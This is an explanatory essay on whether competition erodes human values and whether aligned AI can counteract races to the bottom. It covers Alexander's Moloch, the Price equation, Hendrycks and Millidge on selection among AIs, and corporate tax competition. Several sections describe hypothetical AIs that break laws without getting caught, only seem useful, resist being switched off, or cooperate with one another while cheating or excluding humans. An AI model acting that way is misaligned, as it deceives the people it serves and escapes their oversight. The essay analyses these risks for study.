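# Competitive pressure and human values: can aligned AI counteract races to the bottom?

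## What does it mean for competition to erode human values?

Competition erodes human values when firms, governments, parties or ideas that sacrifice something people care about outgrow those that preserve it. "Human values" here loosely means what people want or would endorse on reflection, such as leisure, honesty, safety, beauty and care for the weak. The term doesn't assume a particular moral theory. Economists and biologists have long studied parts of this process. It has also become a lasting concern among people who think about advanced AI, because they expect AI to speed up competition and make human workers less necessary. Some of them also hope that AI could help people escape these races.

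*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the classic statement of the worry. One of its examples, a lake full of fish farms, comes from his earlier piece, *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted in 2017).

### The fish farms

A thousand identical farms share the lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. When they all pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. If every farm installs one, the water clears and each farm earns $700 a month.

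Now one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999. The other farms earn $699. Their owners see Steve's profits and start to copy him.

If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. An owner who switches off a filter therefore gains $299 a month whatever the others do, but the other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together lose $700. Owners who switch off early still earn more than the $700 they made when everybody filtered. Once 300 filters are off, a farm without one earns only $700 again. At 400, farms without filters earn $600 and farms with them earn $300. At 1,000, every farm is back to earning nothing, and an owner who turned the filter on again alone would lose $299 a month.

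In Alexander's story, Steve then asks the other owners to sign a pact to filter. Everybody signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the signatories begin to leave. If *m* farms filter while the rest pollute, each of the *m* earns *m* − 300 dollars, so a pact of more than 300 farms leaves its members better off than if everyone polluted. But each member would earn still more by leaving, provided the others stayed. Every owner knows the facts and wants a clean lake, but they have no way to enforce a promise. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who runs without a filter. Selling the lake in private parcels would not work, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

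The farmers need to coordinate, which means choosing their actions jointly and making the choice stick when separate choices would leave them worse off. Somebody must find the affected parties, get them to agree on terms and then enforce the terms. Economists call the time, effort and money this takes transaction costs. If there were only two farms on the lake, the owners could probably settle the matter in one conversation.

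Perhaps real people are not this selfish. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, suggests that niceness can win once one or two assumptions are relaxed, for example by lowering the assumed selfishness from 100 per cent to 95. On this lake, that change alone would not be enough. Suppose an owner values a dollar of a neighbour's profit at five cents of his own. Running the filter costs him $299 and saves his neighbours $999, which he values at about $50. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each to think the filter worth running. If the filter cost $40, five cents would be enough. Mild decency can therefore make a large difference when restraint costs little or the harm falls on very many people, but it does little otherwise. The decent owner also earns less than the neighbour who pollutes, and if low earners tend to sell to high earners, owners who don't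 care about their neighbours' profits will slowly take over the lake.

### The general principle

The fish farmers lose only money, which is what they were competing for. The larger fear is losing things other than money. Alexander imagines rats who land on a fertile island and spend their spare time making art. They multiply to 10,000, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation dies. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer of its members. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

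This is selection, in which some variants grow at the expense of others because of traits they pass on. It can happen without any rat deciding that art is worthless. The sweatshop owner in another of Alexander's examples doesn't have to be greedy either. He and his rivals might all like to pay their workers more, but whoever raises wages first has to raise prices and loses customers.

Alexander's principle covers all these cases. When people or groups compete to maximise some quantity X, a chance comes up to get more X by giving up something else of value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others either copy them or disappear. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but the thing they gave up is gone, and the process repeats with the next chance. In a race to the bottom, the thing given up is a standard, such as a wage, a tax rate or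 a safety rule, and each party lowers it for an advantage that vanishes when the others follow.

"Multipolar trap" is a broader term for any situation in which many independent parties each act sensibly for themselves and all end up worse off. It need not involve a race. Alexander describes a country where custom requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and to join in killing anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the custom. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys it. Conditions in that country aren't getting worse, but they are stuck. Alexander thinks a good deal of real life is stuck in the same way. For instance, scientific journals would all benefit from stricter statistics, but each would lose by adopting them first.

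Alexander calls whatever keeps such systems going "Moloch." The Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name from a paper about AI back to Alexander, and from him to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander thought that picturing the system as a demon makes it easier to see that nobody is steering it. His essay's fourteen examples, from arms races to cancer, show that the mechanism is possible in many settings, but they can't show how common it is because he picked them to illustrate it.

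### What holds the process back

If the principle always held, people would long ago have lost everything that could be traded for an advantage. Alexander gives four reasons why they have not and argues that technology weakens each.

Spare resources are one thing that protects human values from competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while nothing forces them to be efficient. Alexander thinks modern economies are in a similar period because wealth has grown faster than population, so people can pursue art and philosophy without being outcompeted. That would end if someone could create new competitors as fast as copying a file, because the copies would multiply until they had used up the surplus. Software can be copied this quickly and humans can't, so the argument that competition erodes values is stronger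 for digital minds than for any human population.

Bodies also set limits. Even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let slaves eat and sleep, so cruelty stops being profitable before it reaches the worst imaginable. Even ordinary technology can do damage by weakening these limits. In his review of *The Two-Income Trap*, Alexander recalled his old, half-joking argument for keeping the stimulant modafinil illegal. He argued that if everyone could sleep less and work longer without side effects, competition would force them to. The extra income would go into bidding wars over positional goods, such as houses near the best schools, where what matters is having more than other families. People would then work sixteen-hour days and end up with about as much as before.

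The main restraint in rich democracies is that competition often rewards what people want anyway. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia, which may be desperate to cut costs but has to sell coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. This protection lasts only while the plantation's profits depend on what drinkers and workers want. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, an owner who uses it will outcompete those who don't. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply than a person, the owner no longer has any commercial reason to care what the pickers want. How much harm follows depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process of search or selection pushes towards whatever scores well on one measure. An owner under little pressure may never find the pesticide, but one whose business is struggling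 to survive will look for it. Writers on AI use the term gradual disempowerment for what happens when the robot case extends to most jobs and then to culture and government. People lose influence because AI has replaced their participation, and this can happen without a sudden takeover.

The last of the four restraints, coordination, is the only one Alexander calls a good reason. It requires an agreement and some means of enforcing it. Governments, guilds, schools and groups of students who shun cheats all have both. But enforcers face rivals of their own. Even an absolute monarch, whom Alexander considers as a possible exception, depends on generals and officials and must keep outbidding anyone else who might buy their loyalty. Alexander is more divided about technology's effect on coordination than about its effect on the other restraints. The internet lets people find one another and organise,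 but it also makes possible markets that nobody can trace or shut down, and a superintelligent AI would be too powerful for any human coalition to hold to an agreement. His forecast is gloomy on balance, but his case that technology must do harm is weakest for coordination.

### Markets, politics and culture

All three have the same structure, but they differ in what grows and who chooses, and these differences affect where a remedy could come from.

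In markets, firms and their practices grow when buyers, workers and investors choose them, and success is measured in profit. Buyers could in principle reward decency, and *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* uses a hypothetical example to explain why they mostly don't. A company called Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and its only rival charges $150. Wanda does something that appals all of them but brings in an extra $10 million. A customer who leaves in protest pays $50 more and costs Wanda $100. Wanda ends up worse off only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and anyone who expects that many to leave can save $50 by staying. The customers are in the same kind of trap as the fish farmers, which lets Wanda carry on. Alexander's solution is a vote, so that no customer has to guess what the others will do.

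Politicians compete too, and voters and donors select them for electability. According to figures that Alexander quoted in 2014, 9 per cent of Americans liked Congress, while 62 per cent of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Each member served their own district, and the country got the combined result. States also compete, but no electorate selects among them. Companies' choice of where to locate rewards low taxes and light rules, and the threat of invasion rewards spending on arms.

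Ideas spread through a culture when people accept them and pass them on. A chain letter can spread without being true or useful, as long as people find it hard to throw away. Nobody has to profit from it, and there may be nobody to regulate. But people can also reject an idea, and that can outweigh a large advantage elsewhere. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim for very large families. The movement calculates that a group that starts at 2 per cent of the population and has eight children per couple, while everyone else has two, would make up half the population within three generations. In the same calculation, it concedes that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, each couple would raise 1.6 adherents, fewer than the two needed to replace themselves, and the movement would shrink despite its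 high birth rate.

### Aligned with whom?

Alexander hoped for a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and permanently suppresses every rival. A more modest hope is that many AI systems, each working for different people, could help those people foresee a trap, negotiate a way out and hold one another to the agreement.

Both hopes depend on what "aligned" means. An aligned AI reliably pursues what its principal wants, the principal being whoever it acts for, but this definition does not settle who that is. Suppose each owner on the lake has an AI adviser, meaning an aligned AI that informs, warns, negotiates or acts for a person or institution. Steve's adviser can work out that switching off the filter earns him $299, and if no enforceable pact is on offer, that is the correct advice. A thousand perfectly faithful advisers could therefore bring the whole lake's earnings to zero.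 They could also notice that they are all making the same calculation and draw up a pact with penalties for leaving it. Alignment with the individual owner is compatible with either result. An AI aligned with a lake authority would keep the filters running, but much then depends on whether the authority answers to the farmers, to the people who eat the fish or to nobody. An AI can be aligned with a user, a firm or society, and success at one is no evidence of success at another.

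### When there is nothing to agree on

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that worries about competition and goodness tend to conflate two different problems, and that Alexander's essay does not separate them well enough.

One kind of competition is negative-sum, meaning it leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. The fish farms are a pure case, and arms races are usually another, since both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Because nobody involved wants the waste, coordination would solve the problem, however hard it is to achieve. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make coordination easier.

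The other problem is inherent disadvantage, which means that good values may lose even when nothing is wasted. Suppose a pact keeps every filter on the lake running. Half the owners close on Sundays because they value rest, while the other half don't want rest and work all seven days. The seven-day farms earn more, and over the years they buy up the others. A lake-wide Sunday closing would cost the seven-day owners money and give them nothing they want, so they have no reason to agree to it. The resting owners could pay them to close, but the payments would help the seven-day farms grow. In Carlsmith's examples, an agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies freely, and an agent that stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't. The strategy-stealing assumption holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith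 doubts this, especially when the competitor has "locust-like" values and wants only to consume and expand.

The same story can illustrate either problem, depending on what the competitors want. If all of Alexander's rats want art and give it up only to survive, an enforceable limit on births would suit them all. But if the foraging sect never cared about art, it has no reason to accept the limit.

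Coordination cannot solve this second problem, because a party that is getting what it wants gains nothing by agreeing to stop. The remaining option is to prevent or restrain the competition itself, for instance by forbidding anyone to create agents with such values or by capping how fast they may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, and he finds it frightening. The King of the Lake enforced a rule that every farmer wanted, but a king who closes the seven-day farms on Sundays overrules half of his subjects and needs enough power to keep doing so.

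## When does competition push values out, and when does it sustain them?

The seven-day farms take over the lake only if three conditions hold. Some farms must rest on Sundays while others don't. A farm's habits must last and spread to any farm its owner buys or inspires. The habit must also affect how fast farms grow. These conditions are variation, inheritance and differential growth, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave as the conditions for natural selection. If any one is missing, the farms that rest are safe. For example, workers at newly bought farms might insist on keeping their Sundays, or the seven-day owners might spend their extra profit on themselves instead of on more farms.

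None of this requires genes, because a successful design can spread when rivals copy it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). People left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, which offered video, tabs and pop-up blocking. Microsoft later rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

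### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v × Δz)

Here z measures the trait. For a habit that a farm either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, so the average, z̄, is the share of farms with the habit, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one period. A farm's growth factor divided by the average growth factor is v, so a farm with v = 1.1 has a growth factor 10 per cent above the average. Δz is the change in z from a farm to whatever succeeds it.

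The selection term, Cov(v, z), is the covariance of growth and trait, which is the average of v × z minus the product of their averages. It is negative when farms with the habit grow more slowly than the rest. The transmission term, E(v × Δz), is the average change within each line of farms, weighted by growth. The equation is true by arithmetic. Each farm's successors count in proportion to its growth, so the new average is the average of v × (z + Δz). Since v averages 1 by definition, subtracting the old average leaves these two terms.

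In biology, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, selection is the change that comes from parents having different numbers of offspring, and transmission is the change that comes from offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. The equation applies equally to learning and culture, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* uses it this way. Outside biology, the transmission term can be large. It includes the effects of a school that teaches honesty, a law that closes every farm on Sundays, and a developer that retrains an AI model before releasing the next version. A law can also work through selection, such as by fining farms that open on Sundays enough that they grow no faster than the others. Selection would have favored the Quiverfull families of the previous section, but transmission would have outweighed it if enough of their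 children had left the church.

*Price's equation made clear* stresses that the equation holds whichever term is larger. To predict anything with it, someone has to assume how fast each type will grow, and pessimists and optimists disagree mostly about that assumption.

### A two per cent disadvantage

Suppose half the firms in an industry keep a costly value, their rivals don't, and no firm adopts or drops it. If the rivals' growth factor each period is set to 1, the keepers' is 0.98 and the average is 0.99. Dividing by that average gives a v of about 0.990 for keepers and 1.010 for rivals. Since z is 1 for keepers and 0 for rivals, the average of v × z is about 0.495. Subtracting the average of z, 0.5, gives a covariance of about −0.005, so the keepers' share falls from 50 per cent to about 49.5 per cent in one period.

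The ratio of keepers to rivals shrinks by 2 per cent every period, so after *t* periods it is 0.98 to the power *t*. The keepers have 12 per cent of the industry after 100 periods and about 1 per cent after 228. If a period is a year, laws, tastes and technology will have changed many times before the keepers fall to 1 per cent. If a period is a week, the fall takes 4.4 years. The size of the gap matters as much as the length of a period. With a gap of 0.1 per cent the keepers need about 4,600 periods to fall to 1 per cent, and with a gap of 20 per cent they need 21.

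If a government brings in a rule that cuts the rivals' growth by 2 per cent, the two types grow equally fast, the covariance is zero and the decline stops. The keepers don't regain the share they had already lost, so if the rule takes effect after 100 periods, they stay at 12 per cent. If the government enforces the rule only well enough to close half the gap, the keepers still fall from a half to 1 per cent, but in 458 periods instead of 228.

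Persuasion can also sustain a value, through the transmission term. If 1 per cent of rivals adopt the value each period, these conversions offset the keepers' slower growth, and the keepers hold half the industry indefinitely. If 2 per cent convert each period, the keepers eventually take over despite growing more slowly.

The keepers' share can also fall while their number grows. If the rivals grow by 3 per cent a period, the keepers still grow by about 0.9 per cent, and after 228 periods there are eight times as many keepers as at the start, though they make up only 1 per cent of the total. That might satisfy someone who wants art or leisure to go on existing, but it won't help people who need a large share, for example when they vote or bid for land.

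### Why the pessimists expect values to lose

People enjoy jokes, dancing, art and conversation partly, perhaps, because these once helped their ancestors win mates and allies. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this link between enjoyment and reproductive success could break. Wit may be a way to show intelligence, for example, but a mind that can prove its abilities more directly has no need to be funny. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until nobody in a complex economy is conscious. In another, the minds stay conscious, but the ones that multiply fastest do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom thought that in some conditions only a single world authority could prevent such outcomes. His scenarios show that competition can preserve intelligence while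 removing everything that made it worth having, but they don't show how likely this is.

Hendrycks explains more specifically where the growth gap would come from. In his example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and some more, so it does better whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. Companies that use such agents expand, and others copy them. In the same way, an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and an AI that its owner can't easily switch off will tend to stay in service. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish, meaning that it spreads the AI's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything.

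Hendrycks also argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, and he thinks several AI generations might fit into minutes. If each of the 228 periods in the example above lasted an hour, together they would take nine and a half days. But a new version counts as a generation only once somebody has compared it with the alternatives and chosen it. If customers renew their contracts once a year, hourly updates don't produce hourly selection among suppliers. This delay disappears if AI systems also take over the testing and choosing, which he expects competition to cause.

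His historical evidence is the path from Deep Blue to modern AI. IBM's chess program, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess and was far stronger, but much harder to understand. Language models then picked up abilities their developers hadn't expected. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, because they also compete to sell products customers can rely on.

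Hendrycks's conclusion also depends partly on how he defines selfishness. He says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often acting selfishly, even without intent. By that standard, a machine can do exactly what its owner and customers want and still be selfish towards the worker it replaced. His conclusion therefore covers both fraud and ordinary automation, although preventing fraud would require different measures from keeping people in work.

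Humans can breed AIs for good behaviour, much as they bred dogs. Hendrycks replies that good behaviour may make an AI less competitive, and that other developers needn't do the same. He also says that once Lewontin's conditions hold, selection is certain and the only open question is how intense it will be. Those conditions do guarantee selection, but they leave its direction open as well as its intensity. They hold just as well in a market where buyers quickly discover deceit and drop the product, and there selection would favour honesty.

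### What imperfect competition protects

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the fourteen examples in Alexander's essay and argued that most of them have not ended in ruin. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage, local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on arms, and almost no cells are cancerous. Mowshowitz considered only Alexander's examples and judged each in a line, so his review can't settle how often races reach the bottom, but it does show that the simple model is incomplete.

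Mowshowitz's next post, *Perfect Competition*, says the argument leaves out that no actual market is perfectly competitive. A perfectly competitive market would have many buyers and sellers and identical products, everyone would know everything relevant, and firms could enter or leave freely. The price would then fall to the cost of producing one more unit, and a producer who spent anything on another goal would go out of business. In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), Mowshowitz describes a local farmers' market, which Google had given him as an example of perfect competition. The cider varies from batch to batch. Shoppers get to know particular sellers and pay a little more to support them. A farmer who loves plum tomatoes grows them even when another crop would earn more. Supermarkets come closer to the ideal, but Mowshowitz found identical packs of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49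 in three shops a few blocks apart.

These imperfections create slack, which lets people put some effort into things other than competing and not go out of business. A farmer with slack can keep growing plum tomatoes. But slack protects him better against bankruptcy than against gradual decline. If his neighbour plants the profitable crop and uses the money to open a second stall, the neighbour's way of farming spreads while both stay in business. Mowshowitz himself notes that most food once came from markets like this one and now comes from supermarkets.

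A reader, Brendan Long, objected that Mowshowitz was confusing value with monopoly profits. Long argued that farmers who have to sell at cost still feed people, and that the world escaped mass poverty by becoming more efficient, without reducing competition. Mowshowitz answered that inefficiency makes some kinds of value possible, even though it is usually bad for the market as a whole. They seem to be talking about different people's values. Fierce competition gives the shopper cheap tomatoes but takes away the farmer's freedom to grow his favourites, and a society might reasonably accept that trade.

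The trade stops being a good one if every shopper is also a producer under the same pressure. Mowshowitz thinks wages would then fall to subsistence. Another reader replied that this happens only when labour is extremely abundant, and that for two centuries people have tended to have fewer children as they grew richer. That reply holds for humans, but not for AI workers whose owners can copy them like files.

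Mowshowitz adds that extreme competition undermines itself. When nobody has the resources to raise children, repair roads or defend shared norms, the system collapses in the next crisis and a less depleted one replaces it. He doesn't think this would protect a technologically advanced world that had stopped changing, and he says his reassurance fails against very powerful AI. His argument explains why people have kept so much of what they value until now, but it doesn't rule out Bostrom's scenarios.

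Slack can also make competitors better. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander imagines animals for whom a partly formed eye is a burden with no benefit. Under severe competition, any lineage with half an eye dies out before it can evolve a complete one. Without competition, a few animals may evolve eyes by chance, but eyes never spread. The species gets eyes fastest at some intermediate level of competition. A society that wants inventions or better institutions may therefore need to shelter them for a while before exposing them to rivals.

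The Nintil reply to Alexander argues that people, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Humans could see a meteorite approaching, for example, and act before it hit. The reply's business example is PayPal, whose staff were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com. In early 2000, the founders of both companies began to fear that a financial crash would ruin them all, so they agreed to a 50–50 merger. Foresight ended a wasteful race within weeks, though it helped that there were only two firms and that both would gain. The reply also praises cartels of struggling manufacturers, but a cartel can end a race among producers by overcharging their customers.

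### How competition can produce cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that competition created human values, whereas Mowshowitz thinks gaps in competition have preserved them.

Millidge begins with plankton. Many species coexist in nearly uniform water, though they compete hard for sunlight and, by Alexander's logic, one superior species should have replaced the rest. Millidge gives several reasons for this diversity. Returns to any one ability diminish, and an organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each species also creates opportunities for others. And when one type becomes common, anything that can exploit or resist it does well. Biologists call this last effect frequency-dependent selection, because a type's growth depends on how common it already is.

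Frequency dependence can change the outcome of the worked example. Suppose the rivals prosper by cheating customers, who grow warier as cheats become more common. The growth gap is 2 per cent when keepers have half the market, 1 per cent when they have 40 per cent, and zero when they have 30 per cent. Below that, the keepers grow faster than the cheats, so selection holds them at 30 per cent without any rule or conversions. But frequency dependence protects only what gains from being rare, and many things people value don't. A farm that rests, for example, doesn't catch up with its rivals just because few farms rest.

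Millidge traces human values to the same sort of competition. Friendship and affection help animals that need allies, curiosity leads them to explore, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them restrain anyone who is becoming too powerful. Societies later developed these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, and into liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs trade instead of fighting. On this view, kindness survives because groups of cooperators beat isolated individuals. Millidge therefore expects little from slack, which he thinks mostly produces random drift. The evidence doesn't require so sharp a disagreement with Alexander, since drift that is useless on its own can still supply variations that competition later tests.

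The human record is a biased sample, however, because only creatures whose ancestors evolved minds and values can ask where values come from. Competition has also produced behaviour that nobody would want to preserve. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the cubs' mother will then mate with them sooner. Millidge accepted in a later exchange with readers that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs wouldn't have to include humans.

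Whether cooperation includes humans depends on how it evolves. One way is through reciprocity. Suppose each partner earns 3 from an honest deal, while a cheater earns 5 once and the cheated partner never deals with it again. Honesty earns more for anyone who expects at least two deals. But if one partner becomes so unproductive that the other gains only 0.1 from each honest deal, the other needs 50 deals to match the 5 it could get by cheating. This arithmetic underlies Hendrycks's claim that AIs would have reason to reciprocate with humans only while humans have something to offer. A very patient AI might still deal honestly for that long. But if cheating would win it something that keeps producing gains, such as land or computers, being patient no longer makes honesty the better choice.

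Reputation, sometimes called indirect reciprocity, extends this to strangers, who may refuse to deal with a known cheat. It protects humans if the AIs care how their partners treat humans. Kinship is less promising. Animals tend to evolve to help a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks notes that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and AIs would resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

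Competition between groups can also favour cooperation, as *Moloch and multi-level selection* argues in reply to Alexander. For example, one group of 100 might have 80 cooperators and 20 cheats, and another 20 cooperators and 80 cheats. In the first, cheats grow by 22 per cent and cooperators by 20, because everyone benefits from the many cooperators. In the second, cheats grow by 2 per cent and cooperators not at all. The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises overall from 50 to 52 per cent (116 of 222), because the more cooperative group grows faster. The gain lasts only while the groups stay different, and cheats keep gaining share within each group. Hendrycks adds that a mixed group of humans and AIs would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans contributed something, and that rivalry between groups tends to make them vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

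The remaining hope is that sufficiently intelligent AIs would reason their way to morality. Hendrycks points out that this would work only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them.

### Would AI populations meet the conditions?

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI could break them. The most important condition is roughly equal power. If one AI controls 40 per cent of the available resources and four others control 15 per cent each, the leader is stronger than any of them but weaker than all four together, so they can still punish it. Millidge thinks most of the politics of an AI world might take place in situations like this, where a coalition can still overpower the strongest AI. Humans are in a worse position than the four smaller AIs. If people contribute almost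 nothing to the coalition, its members can keep the peace among themselves without considering what people want.

Repeated dealings and reputation look easier for AIs, since they could remember every past betrayal and expect to meet again indefinitely. But an owner can copy an AI, retrain it or run it under a new name, and two AIs might even merge. If an AI that cheats can easily shed its identity, other AIs' memories of its behavior are of little use. Those AIs would have to track something harder to change, such as the company answerable for the system.

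Trade must also leave both sides better off. Humans want many different things, so almost any two people can find something to exchange. Millidge contrasts them with two AIs, one that cares only about paper clips and one that cares only about staplers. Each will always want all the metal, so they have much less to trade. Both could still gain by avoiding a war if neither expected to win easily. AIs built to serve many people with varied wants would have more to offer one another, so whether trade benefits both sides depends partly on what developers build.

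Cooperators also need ways to detect and punish deception. AIs might do this far better than humans, because they could inspect one another's code and internal states instead of studying faces. They could also negotiate by exchanging those states directly, which would be faster and convey more than speech. Millidge notes that much of human morality exists to deter cheating, so AIs would have little use for that part of it if cheating became impossible. They might cooperate very well without anything people would recognise as honour or loyalty. People would still have to rely on speech, so Millidge suggests connecting human brains to the AIs' channels, though this is speculation for now.

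His last condition is limited computing power. "Don't steal" is a shortcut that saves people from calculating whether each theft would bring retaliation. An AI that could do the full calculation might conclude that it should never steal, or it might steal whenever it was safe. Shortcuts have protected the weak because people apply them without checking whether the victim can hit back. For humans facing much stronger AIs, losing the shortcut could matter more than any of the other failures.

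Some of these conditions work against each other. Millidge observes that empires stop growing partly because a pharaoh can't trust his generals or tax collectors. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. The same openness that makes AIs good at cooperating could let them combine into much larger units, until few independent parties are left and power is no longer roughly equal.

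His practical advice is to make as many AIs as possible well aligned, with values that overlap even if they differ, so that the majority can band together against the exceptions. In the worked example, a larger starting majority only delays the decline unless its members cooperate. If 99 per cent of AIs started as keepers, instead of half, and still grew 2 per cent more slowly than the rest, they would fall to 1 per cent in 455 periods rather than 228. With weekly periods, the majority would have a little over four more years to agree on a way to close the growth gap.

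## How often do races to the bottom happen, and what has stopped them?

People have long tried to close growth gaps like that one, with mixed results. Nobody knows what share of races reach the bottom, because a count would have to include the races that never started, and those leave no record. Some cases do have good data, and corporate tax is the best measured because almost every country publishes its rate.

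### Taxes on company profits

A country that cuts its tax on profits attracts companies, or at least their profits. A multinational can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, which moves taxable profit without moving a factory. Small countries gain the most from cutting their rates because they have less existing revenue to lose. A country that halves its rate from 25 to 12.5 per cent must attract as much profit from abroad as its own companies already earn to keep its revenue the same. One multinational could bring in enough if those companies earn €1 billion, but if they earn €500 billion, the cut will almost certainly lose money.

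The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 24 per cent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. The OECD, which covers fewer places, puts the average at 28 per cent in 2000 and 21.2 per cent in 2025. Of the 145 jurisdictions in its data, 114 had a lower rate in 2025 than in 2000 and 16 had a higher one. Governments may have cut rates partly because they came to think that lower taxes encourage investment at home, but such a widespread fall is hard to explain without competition.

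Yet rates stopped well above zero, and revenue didn't collapse. Corporate taxes brought in 3.5 per cent of GDP on average in 2023, more than before the pandemic, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). In low-income countries the figure rose from 0.8 per cent in 2000 to 3.1 per cent. The Tax Foundation says governments generally made up for lower rates by cutting back tax reliefs. Published rates can also exaggerate or understate tax competition. Jersey and Guernsey cut theirs to zero in the 2000s, but many companies there already paid very little. Malta's rate is 35 per cent, but it refunds up to six-sevenths of the tax, which leaves 5 per cent. These figures don't show how much governments would have collected without competition, so the loss could still be large.

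In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals with revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that charges 9 per cent, it pays €9 million there, and the agreement lets some government collect the missing €6 million. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, others where the group operates can. The rules exempt some profit tied to payroll and physical assets, but the company pays about €15 million whichever government collects the difference. The low rate therefore no longer attracts the company, and a country that doesn't collect the €6 million leaves it for another government.

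Several tax havens responded as this arithmetic predicts. Bermuda, Jersey and Guernsey introduced 15 per cent taxes for large multinationals in 2025, and all three expect windfalls (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland expects an extra €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). More than 60 countries had put the tax into effect by August 2026 (GGI Global Alliance, *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two*, 2026).

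Hungary held out longest in the European Union. It had cut its corporate tax rate to 9 per cent to attract investment, and in June 2022 it vetoed the EU's version of the minimum tax. Three weeks later the United States, then the tax's main backer, gave notice that it would end its tax treaty with Hungary, though American officials had criticised the treaty for years. Hungary dropped its veto that December. Világgazdaság's *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026) reports that Hungary collected 52.4 billion forints from the tax for 2024, 54 per cent of the forecast. The government now plans to raise its own rate for large firms to 15 per cent, but expects reliefs to lower their effective rate to about 11.25 per cent.

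In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. A year later, 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted a compromise. Groups with headquarters in the US are now exempt from the two rules that let other countries tax their lightly taxed profits elsewhere, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains. They still owe domestic top-up taxes, which Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) confirms for Ireland, so an American company's Irish profits are still taxed at 15 per cent. Only the US can tax the company's profits in the Cayman Islands, which had no top-up tax in 2025, and it does so under its own rules for foreign profits. In the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, Zorka Milin, a campaigner for tax transparency,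 says the compromise both "waters down and preserves" the tax, which seems right. The compromise also gives other countries' companies a reason to demand the same exemption.

The minimum tax probably didn't stop the fall in rates by itself. The average rate had nearly levelled off by 2019, two years before the agreement and five before any country applied it. According to the tax news site Regfollower, the OECD has suggested that anticipation of the tax helped, but that can explain only the later part of the plateau. Governments are also finding other ways to compete. Ireland refunds 35 per cent of what companies spend on research, and the 2026 compromise treats incentives tied to real activity more leniently. A country gains more from subsidising a laboratory than from attracting a patent on paper, but the bidding can still cost taxpayers a great deal.

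### Pollution and the California effect

Since the 1970s, economists have looked for pollution havens, places that attract factories by letting them pollute for free, and have mostly found small effects. Such havens could set off a race to the bottom, with governments elsewhere weakening their rules to keep their factories. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and colleagues put the cost of complying with environmental rules at about 2 per cent of American industry's total costs. Wages, transport and closeness to customers usually matter more to where factories locate.

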